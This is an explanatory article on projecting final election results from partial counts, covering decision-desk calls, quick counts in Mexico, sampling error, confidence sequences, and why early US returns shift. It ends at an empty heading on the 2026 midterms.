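# Predicting final totals from partial counts, and the cost of early calls that turn out wrong

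## What a partial count shows and what has to be predicted

While officials count an election or a season's sales come in, many people want to know a final total that does not exist yet. They have only a partial count, which is the votes or sales recorded so far. To predict the total, they take the recorded part as it stands and estimate the rest. News organisations in the United States do this in thousands of races at every general election. Manufacturers do it when they use a few weeks' orders to decide how much to make for a season.

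In an election, the prediction usually leads to a call, which is a public statement before the count is complete that a named candidate has won. If an organisation later withdraws its call, that is a retraction, even if the candidate eventually wins.

Alaska's election for the US Senate in November 2026 is a useful example because the count was slow. Ten days after Election Day, with 88% of the vote counted, the Democrat Mary Peltola had 125,157 votes and the Republican senator Dan Sullivan had 119,357, a lead of 5,800 for Peltola, as Carbonaro reported in *Mary Peltola's path to winning Alaska Senate race outright* (2026). The vote totals were counted, but the 88% was an estimate because it depends on the expected vote, a prediction of how many votes there will be in the end. It implies a final total of about 289,000 and about 35,000 remaining votes, meaning votes cast but not yet reported.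 Such delays are fairly common. According to PBS News' *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* (2026), the size of the Democratic majorities in both houses of Congress was still undecided a week after Election Day.

### The lead and the remainder

The final total is the counted part plus the remaining part. Leaving aside corrections to votes already reported, only the remaining part is uncertain. Suppose there are two candidates, the leader is ahead by L votes, and R votes remain. If the trailing candidate takes a share s of the remainder, that adds sR votes to one side and (1 − s)R to the other, so the gap closes by (2s − 1)R. To finish ahead, the trailing candidate needs this to be more than L:

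(2s − 1)R > L, which is the same as s > 1/2 + L/(2R).

If officials have counted 800,000 votes and two candidates split them 52% to 48%, the lead is 416,000 − 384,000 = 32,000 votes. With 200,000 votes remaining, the trailing candidate needs more than 1/2 + 32,000/(2 × 200,000), or 58%, of them to win. With 300,000 remaining, the threshold falls to about 55.3%.

| Remaining votes | Part of the expected vote already counted | Share of the remainder the trailing candidate must exceed |
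|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 73% | 55.3% |
| 200,000 | 80% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 89% | 66% |
| 50,000 | 94% | 82% |
| 32,000 | 96% | 100% (a tie at best) |

Margins are easier to work with when other candidates are also drawing votes. The trailing candidate must beat the leader among the remaining votes by more than L/R, the lead divided by the number of votes left. That is 16 percentage points with 200,000 votes left and 10.7 points with 300,000.

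The rows of the table have the same counted votes and the same lead, and differ only in R, which is usually a forecast. Officials may know how many ballots they hold, but not how many will still arrive by post or how many they will reject. Newsweek's *Ranked-choice twist* (2026) reported that, as of 8 November, Alaska had counted 215,906 ballots, held about 51,000 early and absentee ballots, and had sent out another 10,528 absentee ballots that had not been returned. Those figures add up to roughly 277,400. Six days later the state had counted 281,587 votes in the Senate race, and ballots from overseas could still arrive.

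Estimates of the expected vote also rose and fell. The 88% on 13 November implied a total of 289,000. A day later *Alaska* (Sellers, 2026), a blog post about why nobody had called the race, used 277,000 votes and an estimate of 91% counted, which implies about 304,000. *Mary Peltola closes in on 50% threshold in Alaska Senate race* (Hanson, 2026) later gave an estimate of 97% from the Associated Press (AP), the news agency that compiles results across the country. With 281,587 votes counted, that implies about 290,000. Rounding to a whole percentage point accounts for less than 2,000 votes either way, so most of the difference comes from the estimates themselves.

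This affects Sellers's calculation. Peltola then led by 10,412 votes, and with 27,000 remaining, Sullivan needed about 69% of them. If the expected total had been 290,000, only about 13,000 votes would have remained, and Sullivan would have needed about 90%. Either share looks out of reach for a candidate on 46%, but in a closer race an error of that size in R could decide whether a call is safe.

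### Leads that cannot be beaten and leads that almost certainly will not be

When L is greater than R, the trailing candidate would need more than 100% of the remaining votes, so the lead is arithmetically unbeatable. The small results site behind Akashic's *Live results* adopted this as its only rule for 2026. It marks a race as called when the lead over the strongest rival exceeds a deliberately high ceiling on the votes still to come. The site also has a best estimate of the final total, but uses it only to display the percentage counted, because a best estimate can easily turn out too low. The rule can still fail if the ceiling is too low, and the Newsweek figures for Alaska show how a reasonable-looking sum of outstanding ballots can be too low.

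Most calls come long before that point. In the worked example, the lead of 32,000 is far smaller than the 200,000 votes left to count, but the trailing candidate has 48% of the votes so far and needs 58% of the rest. Whether a ten-point improvement is plausible depends on where the remaining votes come from and on the vote mode (by post, early in person or on election day). It also depends on the counting order, which can make the first returns lean to one side. If nothing about the remaining votes makes such an improvement likely, the lead is statistically safe, even though it is still mathematically possible to lose it.

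Alaska had both situations at once by the afternoon of 14 November. Peltola had 140,637 first-choice votes to Sullivan's 129,424, a lead of 11,213. The AP estimated that 97% of the votes had been counted, which, allowing for rounding, left between about 7,200 and 10,200. If that estimate was right, Sullivan could no longer pass Peltola on first choices. But Alaska uses ranked-choice voting, in which a candidate needs more than half of the votes to win outright, and Peltola was 157 votes short of half. If nobody wins outright, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate, move those ballots to the voters' next choices, and repeat.

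Hanson reported an estimate that Peltola needed roughly 52% of the remaining votes to win outright. The same inequality gives this result if all the other candidates are treated as one opponent who led Peltola by 313 votes. The minor candidates and write-ins held 11,526 votes. Had counting stopped there, Senator Sullivan would have needed to be the next choice on at least 11,214 of those, about 97%, to overtake Peltola. This was possible, but there was good reason not to expect it. Newsweek had found that among supporters of one minor candidate, a retired teacher also named Dan Sullivan, more ranked Peltola next than ranked the senator next. The AP had still not called the race on the morning of 15 November.

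The Associated Press' *How we declare winners* says that the agency calls a race only when the trailing candidates no longer have a path to victory, and denies that it makes projections. This condition cannot mean that a comeback is arithmetically impossible, because the AP calls almost all races well before the count is complete. A judgement about unreported votes is a prediction, even when it is an extremely safe one. The AP's wording shows how little doubt the agency will accept.

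### Win probability and calibration

A win probability measures that doubt. It is the probability, given the count so far, that a candidate will lead in the final total. It can be found by adding up the probabilities of all the ways the remaining votes could fall that would leave the candidate ahead.

In the example with 800,000 votes counted, suppose an analyst expects the trailing candidate to get 48% of the remaining votes, the same share as in the counted part. Suppose also that the errors in such forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical miss) of 4 points, an illustrative figure. If 200,000 votes are left, the trailing candidate must beat the forecast by 10 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, to win, so the leader's win probability is about 99.4%. If 300,000 are left, 7.3 points is enough, and the leader's probability drops to about 96.7%. The extra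 100,000 ballots make an upset about five times as likely, even though the counted votes are the same. An analyst who is unsure how many ballots are left has to allow for both possibilities.

A single result cannot prove a win probability right or wrong unless the stated probability was 0% or 100%. A candidate with a 90% chance still loses one time in ten. Many results together can show calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of forecasts that prove right. Of a thousand candidates given a 90% chance, about 900 should win. If only 800 do, the forecaster is overconfident, while 980 wins would mean the forecaster could have made the calls earlier or with more confidence. At very high confidence, this check needs a great many races. A desk that called every race at exactly 99.5%, the level that 270toWin's *Making the Call* (2020) reported for NBC and ABC, should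 be wrong about once in 200 calls, so a clean record over fifty races would be weak evidence of its calibration.

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. Someone who picked a candidate at random in every two-candidate race and gave that candidate a 50% chance of winning would be well calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone predict the winners.

### Forecasts from returns and forecasts from polls

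The forecasts so far use returns, the votes that officials have counted and reported, while polls use what people say about their vote. A pre-election poll can be wrong because people change their minds or stay at home. An exit poll avoids that problem by interviewing voters as they leave, but it still depends on who agrees to answer. ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026) describes how interviewers stand outside randomly selected polling places and approach voters at a fixed interval, such as every fifth or ninth voter.

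So many people now vote early or by post that interviews at polling places no longer reach enough of the electorate. For 2026 the AP and six television news organisations shared a larger survey, the Voter Poll, run by the research firm SSRS. WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports plans for about 75,000 interviews across all 50 states in the days before the election, and about 25,000 more in person in 15 states. Interviewers go back to people who had not yet voted and ask how they voted in the end.

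Such surveys are enough to call a race by themselves only when it is lopsided. ABC News may project a winner from the Voter Poll when the margin is large, but it bases most of its projections on actual votes and never projects a winner before the last scheduled poll closing in a state. The AP's practice in 2024 was similar, as Yoon explained in *How the AP is able to declare winners* (2024). Some of its calls at closing time need no forecast because the race has only one candidate, as nearly 2,000 races did that year. In other races, one party has a long history of easy wins, and the AP uses its voter survey to confirm that nothing unusual has happened. If the survey departs from the state's voting history, the AP waits for votes.

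In 2020 the AP called Wyoming for Donald Trump and Massachusetts for Joe Biden at poll closing. Trump won Wyoming by 44 points, and Biden won Massachusetts by 34. Before any returns, L in the inequality is zero and R is the whole vote, so the trailing candidate needs just over half of it to win. Confidence in the call comes entirely from evidence that this candidate will not get close to half. A survey that is wrong by several points can still support a call when the expected margin is 40 points, but not when it is two.

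### Who counts and who calls in the United States

The United States has no national body that collects and publishes election results. Thousands of local offices run the elections under state rules, and some states do not keep an up-to-date total. PBS News' *News media don't run elections. Why do they call the winners?* reports that certification can come within days in New Hampshire, while California's final results take until early December. News organisations stepped in during the 1800s, when returns travelled slowly, and added up each state's figures to announce the winner, according to a history on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site.

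The AP has declared election winners for nearly 180 years and now does so in about 5,000 contested races at a general election. *How and why the AP declares winners on election night* (Sweedler, 2025) explains that reporters collect results from local officials, others take them from state and county websites, and the AP makes as many as 21,000 updates an hour. Its analysts then ask how many ballots are left, where they are and how people cast them. If there is no official figure for the outstanding vote, the AP estimates turnout. It describes a competitive race as "too early to call" while officials are still working through large numbers of votes. It may describe a race as "too close to call" if there is no clear winner once the only ballots left are late-arriving absentee ballots and provisional ballots, whose validity officials must still check.

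Other organisations have their own decision desks, the teams that decide when to make a call. The desks work separately, so they can differ for days about the same count. According to 270toWin, Biden had 253, 264 or 273 electoral votes in November 2020, depending on the organisation. The desks differed in how they modelled the uncounted votes and how certain they wanted to be before making a call. These calls have no legal force. Officials keep counting, and their certified result decides who takes office.

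Computer projection of election results began in 1952, when CBS used the early computer UNIVAC and a model by the statistician Max Woodbury to predict the presidential winner. Fienberg's *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (2011) recounts this history. In 1960 RCA, which owned NBC, hired the consulting firm CEIR to develop a fast projection procedure, with Woodbury and the statistician John Tukey among its consultants. Tukey assembled a team for the 1962 congressional election. Much of the team's data consisted of swings, which are changes in a party's vote share from a baseline, the earlier result in the same place. The team modeled swing and turnout separately, and turnout was harder to model. NBC used these methods through the 1980 election and switched to exit polls in 1982. Whenever colleagues asked to publish the details, Tukey said it was too soon,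 and some of those details may now be lost.

### The same problem in sales

A company that follows its sales through a year is in much the same position. Each week's sales are reported together as a batch, like the votes in a counting round, and the result is the year's total or the company's market share. If two brands compete for first place, the same inequality applies, with L as one brand's lead in units and R as the units the two will sell in the rest of the year.

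A company can forecast the year's total sales by dividing sales so far by the share of annual sales that normally falls in that period. This share takes the place of the percentage counted. Suppose a toy has sold 40,000 units by the end of March. If those months usually bring in 20% of the year's sales, the forecast is 200,000 units; if they bring in 25%, it is 160,000. A difference of five percentage points in the assumed share changes the forecast by 40,000 units, as many as the company has sold so far.

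Predicting a year's sales from early orders differs from calling an election in two ways. Once voting ends, the remaining votes have all been cast, even if nobody knows how many there are. Most of the year's customers, however, have not yet decided to buy, and a price cut or a rival product can still change what they do. The second difference is that a news organisation only needs to know who will finish first, so it can be wrong about the final margin by several points and still make a correct call. A manufacturer has to choose a quantity, so every error in the total leaves it with unsold stock or with customers it cannot supply.

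## When the counted part is a random sample

A partial count is easiest to interpret when it is a random sample, meaning that chance alone decides which ballots are in it and every ballot has a known chance of selection. Ordinary election-night returns are not a random sample because the order in which places and voting methods report is not random. Some election authorities obtain a random sample by randomly selecting polling stations before the vote.

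Suppose that N people voted, that a share p of them chose one candidate, and that officials draw n ballots without replacement, so no ballot can come up twice. The standard error is the typical distance between the sample share and the true share:

SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ].

The first fraction is the usual error for independent draws. The second is the finite-population correction, which reduces the error as the sample includes more of the ballots and brings it to zero when n = N. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) restates a related result that Hoeffding proved in 1963. That result implies that drawing without replacement never makes the sample total more variable than drawing with replacement.

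With 10,000 ballots counted out of a million and two candidates tied, the first fraction gives a standard error of 0.5 points, and the correction reduces it by only half a percent. The margin between the candidates is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it changes twice as much as the share. Its standard error is therefore about one percentage point, and a 95% interval extends about two points either way. The size of the electorate hardly matters at this stage, so the same 10,000 ballots would be almost as informative about 100 million votes.

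In the earlier example, the trailing candidate had 48% of the first 800,000 votes and needed 58% of the last 200,000. If the counted ballots were a random sample, the remaining 200,000 would be one too. The standard error of the difference between the two parts would be √[p(1 − p)(1/800,000 + 1/200,000)], or about 0.125 points, so the ten-point improvement the candidate needed would be 80 standard errors. Chance is also too small to explain the four-point typical miss assumed in that example, almost all of which would have to come from real differences between counted and uncounted places.

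### Whole polling stations instead of single ballots

A quick count estimates an election result from all the votes at a random sample of polling stations. It samples stations because nobody can draw individual ballots from all over a country on election night. Observer groups often call this a parallel vote tabulation, since they collect the figures independently of the official count.

Neighbours tend to vote alike, so 500 ballots from one station are less informative than 500 from all over the country. Shares differ from station to station by more than chance alone would produce, which is known as between-batch variation. If m stations of equal size are drawn from M, and their shares have a standard deviation of S, the standard error becomes

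SE = √(1 − m/M) × S/√m.

The number of stations now matters more than the number of ballots. Suppose the 10,000 ballots come from 20 stations with 500 voters each, and S is 10 points. The standard error is then about 2.2 points for the share and 4.5 points for the margin. If the 10,000 ballots had been drawn individually, the standard error of the margin would be one point. The sample from 20 stations is about as precise as 500 ballots drawn individually.

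Stratification recovers some of the lost precision. The designers divide the stations into groups, or strata, whose sizes they know, and draw a fixed number from each, so differences between the strata no longer add to the error. Suppose half of the stations are urban and average 58% for a candidate, half are rural and average 42%, and shares within each group have a standard deviation of 6 points. The overall standard deviation is still 10 points, but with ten stations drawn from each group, only the 6-point variation within groups contributes to the error, and the standard error of the margin drops from 4.5 points to 2.7.

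### Mexico's quick count in 2024

Mendoza's *Estadística y Elecciones. El Conteo Rápido 2006* explains that Mexico's official district counts begin on the Wednesday after a Sunday election. A separate programme publishes tally sheets as they arrive, but those are not a random sample, so the National Electoral Institute (INE) also runs a quick count, the conteo rápido, under a committee of statisticians. INE's *Descripción general de los Conteos Rápidos* (2024) says the quick count is meant to estimate each candidate's percentage and the turnout.

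For the presidential election of 2 June 2024, the committee used the 300 federal districts as strata and drew polling stations at random within each. INE's *Criterios científicos, logísticos y operativos para la realización de los Conteos Rápidos* (2024) reports that, based on calculations with the 2018 results, 7,500 stations would give 95% intervals at most 0.47 percentage points wide. The committee added 102 stations in two states an hour behind central time because it expected late reports there. This brought the sample to 7,602 of 170,174 stations, or 4.5%.

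Sampling whole stations is less precise than sampling the same number of ballots individually. Palco Quintanarroense, a regional news site, put the number of voters at 60.1 million, about 353 per station, so 7,500 stations hold some 2.6 million ballots. If that many ballots were drawn individually, the interval for a candidate near half the vote would be only about 0.12 points long. The planned interval was four times as long, even with stratification. About 174,000 individually drawn ballots would have given an interval of the same length.

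INE's *Informe Final de Actividades* (2024) describes how the committee drew the sample two days before the vote, in a public session with a notary present. Three volunteers from the audience each wrote down a six-digit number, and three others entered the numbers again as a check. A program running on a new computer used the numbers as its seed to select the stations. INE kept the list secret until it had published the estimates, although its field staff had to know which stations to report from.

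On election day, field staff took the figures from the counting workbook at each sampled station and sent them in by telephone or mobile app. The committee worked in a closed office without outside communication and received an updated file every five minutes. Results from the first two stations arrived at 18:00. The committee had 45.6% of the sample by 21:00 and 64.3% by 22:00. It made its final estimate at 22:50 from 5,651 stations, 74.3% of the sample, including at least one from every district.

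A ratio estimator is one standard way to turn such data into a national percentage. For each stratum, the statistician multiplies a candidate's average vote per sampled station by the number of stations in the stratum, then adds the results to estimate the candidate's total. Dividing that by an estimate of all votes, calculated the same way, gives the percentage. Suppose the strata are two districts. One has 600 stations, and the candidate averages 200 votes out of 350 at the sampled stations. The other has 400 stations, and the candidate averages 100 out of 300. The estimated totals are 160,000 votes out of 330,000, or 48.5%. Averaging the two districts' percentages would give 45.2%.

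In 2024 three teams made separate estimates. Some members used a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many resamples of the stations to measure how much the answer varies, and others used Bayesian models. The committee published ranges that ran from the lowest limit any team found to the highest.

| Candidate | Published range | Official count |
|---|---|---|
| Claudia Sheinbaum | 58.3–60.7% | 59.76% |
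| Xóchitl Gálvez | 26.6–28.6% | 27.45% |
| Jorge Álvarez Máynez | 9.9–10.8% | 10.32% |

Sheinbaum's range was 2.4 points wide, five times the planned maximum. Losing a quarter of the stations at random would have widened the interval to only about 0.54 points. Most of the remaining width probably comes from taking the union of several intervals and from the teams' allowances for missing data.

INE gives official counts for the presidential race and for eight of the nine state races in which it also ran quick counts, and all 29 candidates finished inside their wide ranges. Ranges with exactly 95% coverage would miss one or two of 29 results on average, so these look slightly cautious, though 29 related results are too few to be sure. USMEX (2024), the US-Mexican studies centre at the University of California San Diego, reported that INE checked the official presidential count by recounting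 67% of the ballot packages, and that the recount confirmed the work of the polling-station staff.

### Stations that report late

Rodríguez, Nieto-Barajas and Pérez-Pérez (2022) report in *Dealing with missing data under stratified sampling designs* that no Mexican quick count has received its whole sample in time. In the six federal counts they list, from 2003 to 2021, the share of the sample that arrived ranged from 67.5% in 2018 to 95.1% in the 2006 presidential election.

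Requesting more stations than an estimate needs can protect its precision. In the State of Mexico's 2017 election for governor, the committee needed 1,200 of 18,605 stations but requested 1,818, because only 66% of the state's sample had arrived in time in 2015. It received 1,347. In *Análisis estadístico ex post del conteo rápido institucional*, Erdely Ruiz (2018) later drew 100,000 simulated samples from the official results. Against a target of 0.5 points, 95% of the estimates for the winner were within 0.47 points of the official result with 1,200 stations, and within 0.45 with 1,347.

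Adding stations to the sample does not reduce bias, however. If the stations that report on time differ from the late ones, the estimate is off by that difference times the fraction of the sample that is missing. For example, if a quarter of the sampled stations are missing and a candidate's share is four points lower in them than in the rest, the estimate is one point too high, whether the sample has 1,000 stations or 100,000.

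Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of lateness. One depends on facts the committee knows for every station, such as whether it is rural and how many registered voters it has. Statisticians can correct for this kind by giving more weight to stations that reported and resemble the late ones. The other kind depends on the votes themselves, for instance when party representatives dispute a close tally. Statisticians cannot measure that effect directly from the stations that have reported.

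Their Bayesian method builds on a model that Mendoza and Nieto-Barajas published in 2016. In a station with l registered voters, the model treats a party's vote as a draw from a bell curve with mean lθ and variance proportional to l, where θ is the party's share of registered voters in that district. The computer draws a plausible value of θ for every district, weights the values by registered voters and adds them up. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the national results gives the interval.

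The 2016 version needed at least two stations in a district before it could use any of them. Rodríguez and colleagues changed the starting assumptions so that one is enough. When a district has too little information, they fill the gap with data from a wider group of districts that past elections showed to be similar. Because filling each gap with a single value makes the data look more certain than they are, Rodríguez and colleagues also widen the intervals. Their alternative, multiple imputation, fills the gaps several times with different plausible values, and the variation between the completed samples makes the interval wider.

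The 2024 committee still considered missing stations a serious risk. It warned in its final report to INE that estimates from a greatly reduced sample could be inaccurate and damage the quick count's credibility. The risk was lower in 2024 because Sheinbaum led by more than 30 points, but it would be greater in a close election.

### The decision not to announce in 2006

In Mexico's close 2006 presidential election, the quick-count committee of the Federal Electoral Institute (IFE), INE's predecessor, sampled 7,636 stations in 481 strata, which separated urban from rural areas within districts. It expected a precision of about 0.3 points. Under the stopping rule in IFE's *Informe del Comité del Conteo Rápido de la elección presidencial*, the committee would name a winner only if the intervals for the top two candidates, each with at least 95% confidence, were at least 0.6 points apart. IFE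 and the parties had also agreed beforehand on the wording of the announcement for every possible outcome.

By 22:15 the committee had results from 7,263 polling stations, 95.1% of the sample, and three sets of estimates for Felipe Calderón of the National Action Party and Andrés Manuel López Obrador of a left-wing coalition. One set came from a classical method that followed the stratified design, and another from a Bayesian method. The third came from a robust method that began by treating the stations as one simple random sample, then took the strata into account as more of their stations reported.

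| Method | Calderón | López Obrador | Distance between intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 35.25–37.40% | 34.24–36.38% | overlap of 1.13 points |
| Classical | 35.68–36.53% | 34.97–35.70% | overlap of 0.02 points |
| Bayesian | 35.77–36.40% | 35.07–35.63% | 0.14 points |

None of the three methods met the rule, so at 23:00 IFE's president told the country that the quick count could not identify a winner. The district count later gave Calderón 35.89% and López Obrador 35.31%, according to IFE's *Conteo Rápido, PREP y Cómputos Distritales* (2006). The intervals from all three methods contained both results. The gap was 0.58 points and the rule required 0.6, so even a perfect estimate would have failed it.

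Erdely Ruiz's *La falacia del empate técnico electoral* (2018) criticises the decision and concludes that the evidence was strong enough that night to name a winner. Requiring a gap between the two candidates' intervals is stricter than testing the lead itself. The midpoints of the Bayesian intervals put Calderón 0.74 points ahead. Even if the errors in the two shares ran in exactly opposite directions, the standard error of the lead would be about 0.30 points, which implies a win probability of about 99%. The same calculation with the classical intervals gives about 97%.

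Those are worst-case figures, and the true probabilities were probably higher. But they don't account for the stations that had not reported or any later corrections to the tally sheets, and both figures are below the 99.5% that two American networks have reportedly used. Mendoza, who sat on the committee, considered a wrong announcement by the electoral authority unacceptable, and the rule reflected that view. He also argued that it was useful for the public to know that neither candidate could yet justify claiming victory, though both did claim it.

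### Intervals that allow repeated looks

These committees analyze their data repeatedly; in 2018 they ran their models on partial samples every five minutes, according to Posit's *Mexican electoral quick count night with R*. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time if it is computed once, at a time fixed in advance. Each further look increases the chance that at least one interval misses the true value.

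A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each draw, that all contain the true value with at least 95% probability. An analyst can look after every ballot and stop at any time, for any reason. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed such sequences for finite populations, like a box of ballots, in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020).

In one of their constructions for two candidates, K is the unknown number of votes for the first candidate among all N ballots.

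1. For each possible K from 0 to N, compute P(K), the probability of drawing the ballots seen so far, in the order they came, if K were the true number.
2. Average P(K) over all the possible values of K. Equal weights are the simplest choice.
3. Rule out every K for which the average is at least 20 times P(K). The interval runs from the lowest to the highest K that is left.

For the true K, the ratio in step 3 starts at 1 and on average does not rise with the next ballot. Jean Ville proved that a non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The true K therefore has at least a 95% chance of never being ruled out, however often the count is checked.

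The guarantee costs some precision. With a million ballots, an even split and equal weights, the intervals for a candidate's share are approximately these:

| Ballots drawn | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±5.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.98 points | ±1.9 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.29 points | ±0.62 points |
| 500,000 | ±0.10 points | ±0.22 points |

The sequence is about twice as wide, and it shrinks to the exact result once all the ballots are counted. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) presents a newer version that is always narrower and suggests using it for vote audits. Auditors who draw paper ballots at random to check a declared result could stop as soon as the interval rules out a different winner. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also developed sequences that need only a known minimum and maximum, so they can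 be used for whole polling stations, where a share can be anything from 0 to 100%.

Confidence sequences require data to arrive in random order, so they would not solve the problem of late stations. A quick count's stations are a random sample, but the fast ones report first. The committee could restore the guarantee by using the stations strictly in the order they were drawn, but then one slow station would delay all those after it.

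## Why the first returns are often misleading

On election night, returns come in the order local offices finish them, and that order is related to how people voted. Some places report before others, and within each place, officials report votes cast by some methods before others.

Suppose a state consists of a rural county, where 400,000 people vote and 40% choose the Democrat, and a city, where 600,000 people vote and 60% choose the Democrat. The Democrat's final share is 52%. If the county has reported 90% of its votes and the city 40%, the Democrat has only 48% of the 600,000 votes reported.

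Now suppose that every place votes alike, but the 40% of voters who vote by post give the Democrat 70% of their votes, and the 60% who vote on election day give the Democrat 40%. The final share is again 52%. The Democrat starts at 70% if officials report the postal ballots first and at 40% if they report them last.

The error in a partial count is the difference between a party's share of the remaining votes and its share of the counted votes, multiplied by the fraction of votes still to be counted. The same formula applies to late polling stations in a quick count. In the first example, the Democratic share is 48% of the counted votes and 58% of the remaining votes, and the remaining votes are 40% of the total, so the error is four points.

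### Rules and practices that set the order

Small rural counties have few ballots and finish quickly, while a large urban county may have hundreds of precincts. In the United States the small counties also tend to vote Republican. *One Shift, Two Shifts, Red Shift, Blue Shift* (Curiel, Stewart and Williams, 2021) tracked the 2020 presidential count using results saved from the New York Times website every few minutes. Three hours after the polls closed, the counties that Donald Trump won had reported 70.4% of their votes, compared with 60.6% in the counties that Joe Biden won. The gap took about two weeks to close.

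Postal ballots take more work to count than ballots cast in person. A person who votes on election day usually feeds the ballot into a scanner, and after the polls close someone takes the memory card to the county office. For a postal ballot, staff have to verify the voter's identity, open the envelope, flatten the ballot and scan it, and they copy damaged ballots by hand. Some states let staff do much of this before election day, which is called preprocessing. Postal results can then be ready when the polls close and come out first. Where the law forbids preprocessing, most postal results come out late.

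In Georgia in 2020, postal ballots made up a large part of both the earliest and the latest returns. The first report, at 7:26 p.m., covered about 4% of the vote and gave Biden 55%, with 109,587 votes to Trump's 88,626. The next, twenty minutes later, added 21,774 votes for Biden and 59,213 for Trump. Stewart's *Blue Shift, Red Shift?* puts the low point of Biden's share at 42%, an hour and a half after the first report. His share then rose slowly, and he took the lead early on Friday morning. Georgia had counted 99.5% of its election-day votes within seven hours of the polls closing, but took 80 hours to count the same share of its postal ballots.

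Curiel and colleagues also estimated how much state rules slowed the count in Washington, D.C., and every state except Alaska, which did not start counting postal ballots until about ten days after the election. The table gives the estimated change in the share of the final vote reported, in percentage points, with the other two factors held constant.

| Hours after polls closed | Ban on preprocessing | Ten points more postal voting | One more day for postal ballots to arrive |
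|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −17.7 | −3.1 | no clear effect |
| 8 | −15.1 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| 24 | −5.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 48 | −3.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The estimates for the preprocessing ban are the least stable. When the researchers recorded only whether a state accepted late ballots, not for how many days, the ban's effect at four hours fell to 12.9 points, and after a day it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Later deadlines also had an effect at eight hours, which is odd because hardly any late ballots could have arrived by then. Curiel and colleagues suggest that a later deadline lets officials work more slowly, but states with generous deadlines may count slowly for other reasons.

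### The blue shift

Edward Foley, an election-law scholar at Ohio State University, found in *A Big Blue Shift* (2013) that votes counted after election night in American elections had begun to favour Democrats. This pattern became known as the blue shift, after the party's colour. Foley and Stewart, in *Explaining the Blue Shift in Election Canvassing*, then examined these late-counted votes in presidential elections from 1948 to 2016 and found that their persistent growth began in 2004. The shift was larger in Democratic states and in states with more provisional ballots, which a 2002 federal law had required states to offer. The timing is consistent with provisional ballots contributing to the shift, but a comparison between states cannot prove that they did.

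The national blue shift is small. From about the Thursday morning after the election to the final result, it was 0.75 points in 2012 and 1.02 in 2016. For 2020, Curiel and colleagues put it at only 0.17 points, measured from 30 hours after the polls closed in each state, a similar but not identical starting point.

Measured from one hour after the polls closed, the 2020 count moved first towards Trump and then back towards Biden. Biden had 56.8% of the votes for the two main candidates at that point, compared with 52.3% in the end. By the sixth hour his share was 0.9 points below its final level, and most people remember the slow recovery from there. After excluding reports from before a state had counted 10% of its votes, Stewart found that Biden's share grew in only 13 states up to midnight on Wednesday.

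Early counts in individual states were much further from the final results than the national figures suggest. The gap between a state's reported and final two-party share had a standard deviation of 9.0 points after one hour, 3.3 after four, 2.2 after eight and 1.8 after a day. For the margin between the candidates, the standard deviations are twice as large. Even so, most states were lopsided enough for the early leader to win. The leader after four hours went on to win in 45 of 51 places, including Washington, D.C., and after a day the eventual loser was still ahead only in Georgia and Pennsylvania.

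First returns are more likely to mislead in congressional races because many are close. Li, Hyun and Alvarez (2021), in *Why Do Election Results Change after Election Day?*, compared the 2018 House results on the morning after the election with the final results. The later votes moved the result towards the Republican in only 34 seats. Six Democrats won after trailing that morning, five of them in the 30 seats that the New York Times had rated as toss-ups.

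California had several of these reversals. It now sends every registered voter a postal ballot, many people keep theirs until election day, and ballots postmarked in time can arrive up to seven days later. Who returns a ballot early also matters. Lost Coast Outpost's *Beware the ‘Red Mirage’ if California Republicans Have an Election Night Lead* (2026) explains this with the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026. The Republican Spencer Pratt led the progressive council member Nithya Raman in the early returns, but she overtook him and reached the general election. Most people had voted by mail, but the city's Republicans had sent their ballots in sooner. Many Democrats had waited because they were unsure whom to support in the crowded race for governor on the same ballot.

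### Why the direction differs between states and years

States that report postal and early votes first usually start out more Democratic than they finish. Ohio is one of them, as WHYY's *Want to follow election results like a pro?* explains. States that report election-day votes first start out more Republican. Pantazi's historical analysis for Axios, *Charted* (2026), gives examples from several Senate races. Where the percentage counted is known, readers can use the final margin to work out the margin among the votes that were still missing.

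| Race | Counted | Republican lead at that point | Final Republican lead | Lead among the remaining votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio 2024, 9 p.m. | about 50% | 0 points | 4 points | about 8 points |
| Maine 2020, 11 p.m. | 16% | 18 points | 9 points | about 7 points |
| Alaska 2020, 6 a.m. | 37% | 28 points | 13 points | about 4 points |

The lead in a state can also change hands more than once during the count. In Michigan in 2024, the Democrat Elissa Slotkin led by 13 points at 9 p.m., trailed by three at midnight and won by less than half a point.

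Pantazi found that the early count was more Democratic than the final result in all three national elections from 2020 to 2024 in 19 states, including Pennsylvania, Arizona, Florida and Texas. It was more Republican all three times in nine states, including Virginia, Indiana and Tennessee, and had no consistent lean in 13. If the direction were a coin toss, about ten of the 41 states would have leaned the same way in all three elections. In fact 28 did, so a state's past direction is useful information, but the direction changes often enough that a desk can't treat it as fixed.

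Changes in the law and in voters' habits can weaken a state's usual pattern. Georgia now requires counties to report early in-person and postal votes within an hour of the polls closing, which Stewart expected to release 75% to 80% of the state's votes at once. Michigan now allows officials to begin processing postal ballots before election day. In 2020 Democrats voted by post at much higher rates than Republicans, but before the 2024 election Stewart noted that more Republicans were voting early, which makes the party split more similar across voting methods and the later shift smaller.

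The national count has its own bias because states finish at different speeds. In every national election from 2018 to 2024, the House and Senate votes counted by 9 p.m. Eastern time were four to nine points more Republican than the final result. By that hour, most of Florida's votes have been reported but none of California's. In 2022, Florida alone supplied 40% of the Senate votes counted by then. Curiel and colleagues found an early Democratic lean, but they measured time from when each state's polls closed, so California's first hour counted alongside Florida's.

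### The midterms of November 2026

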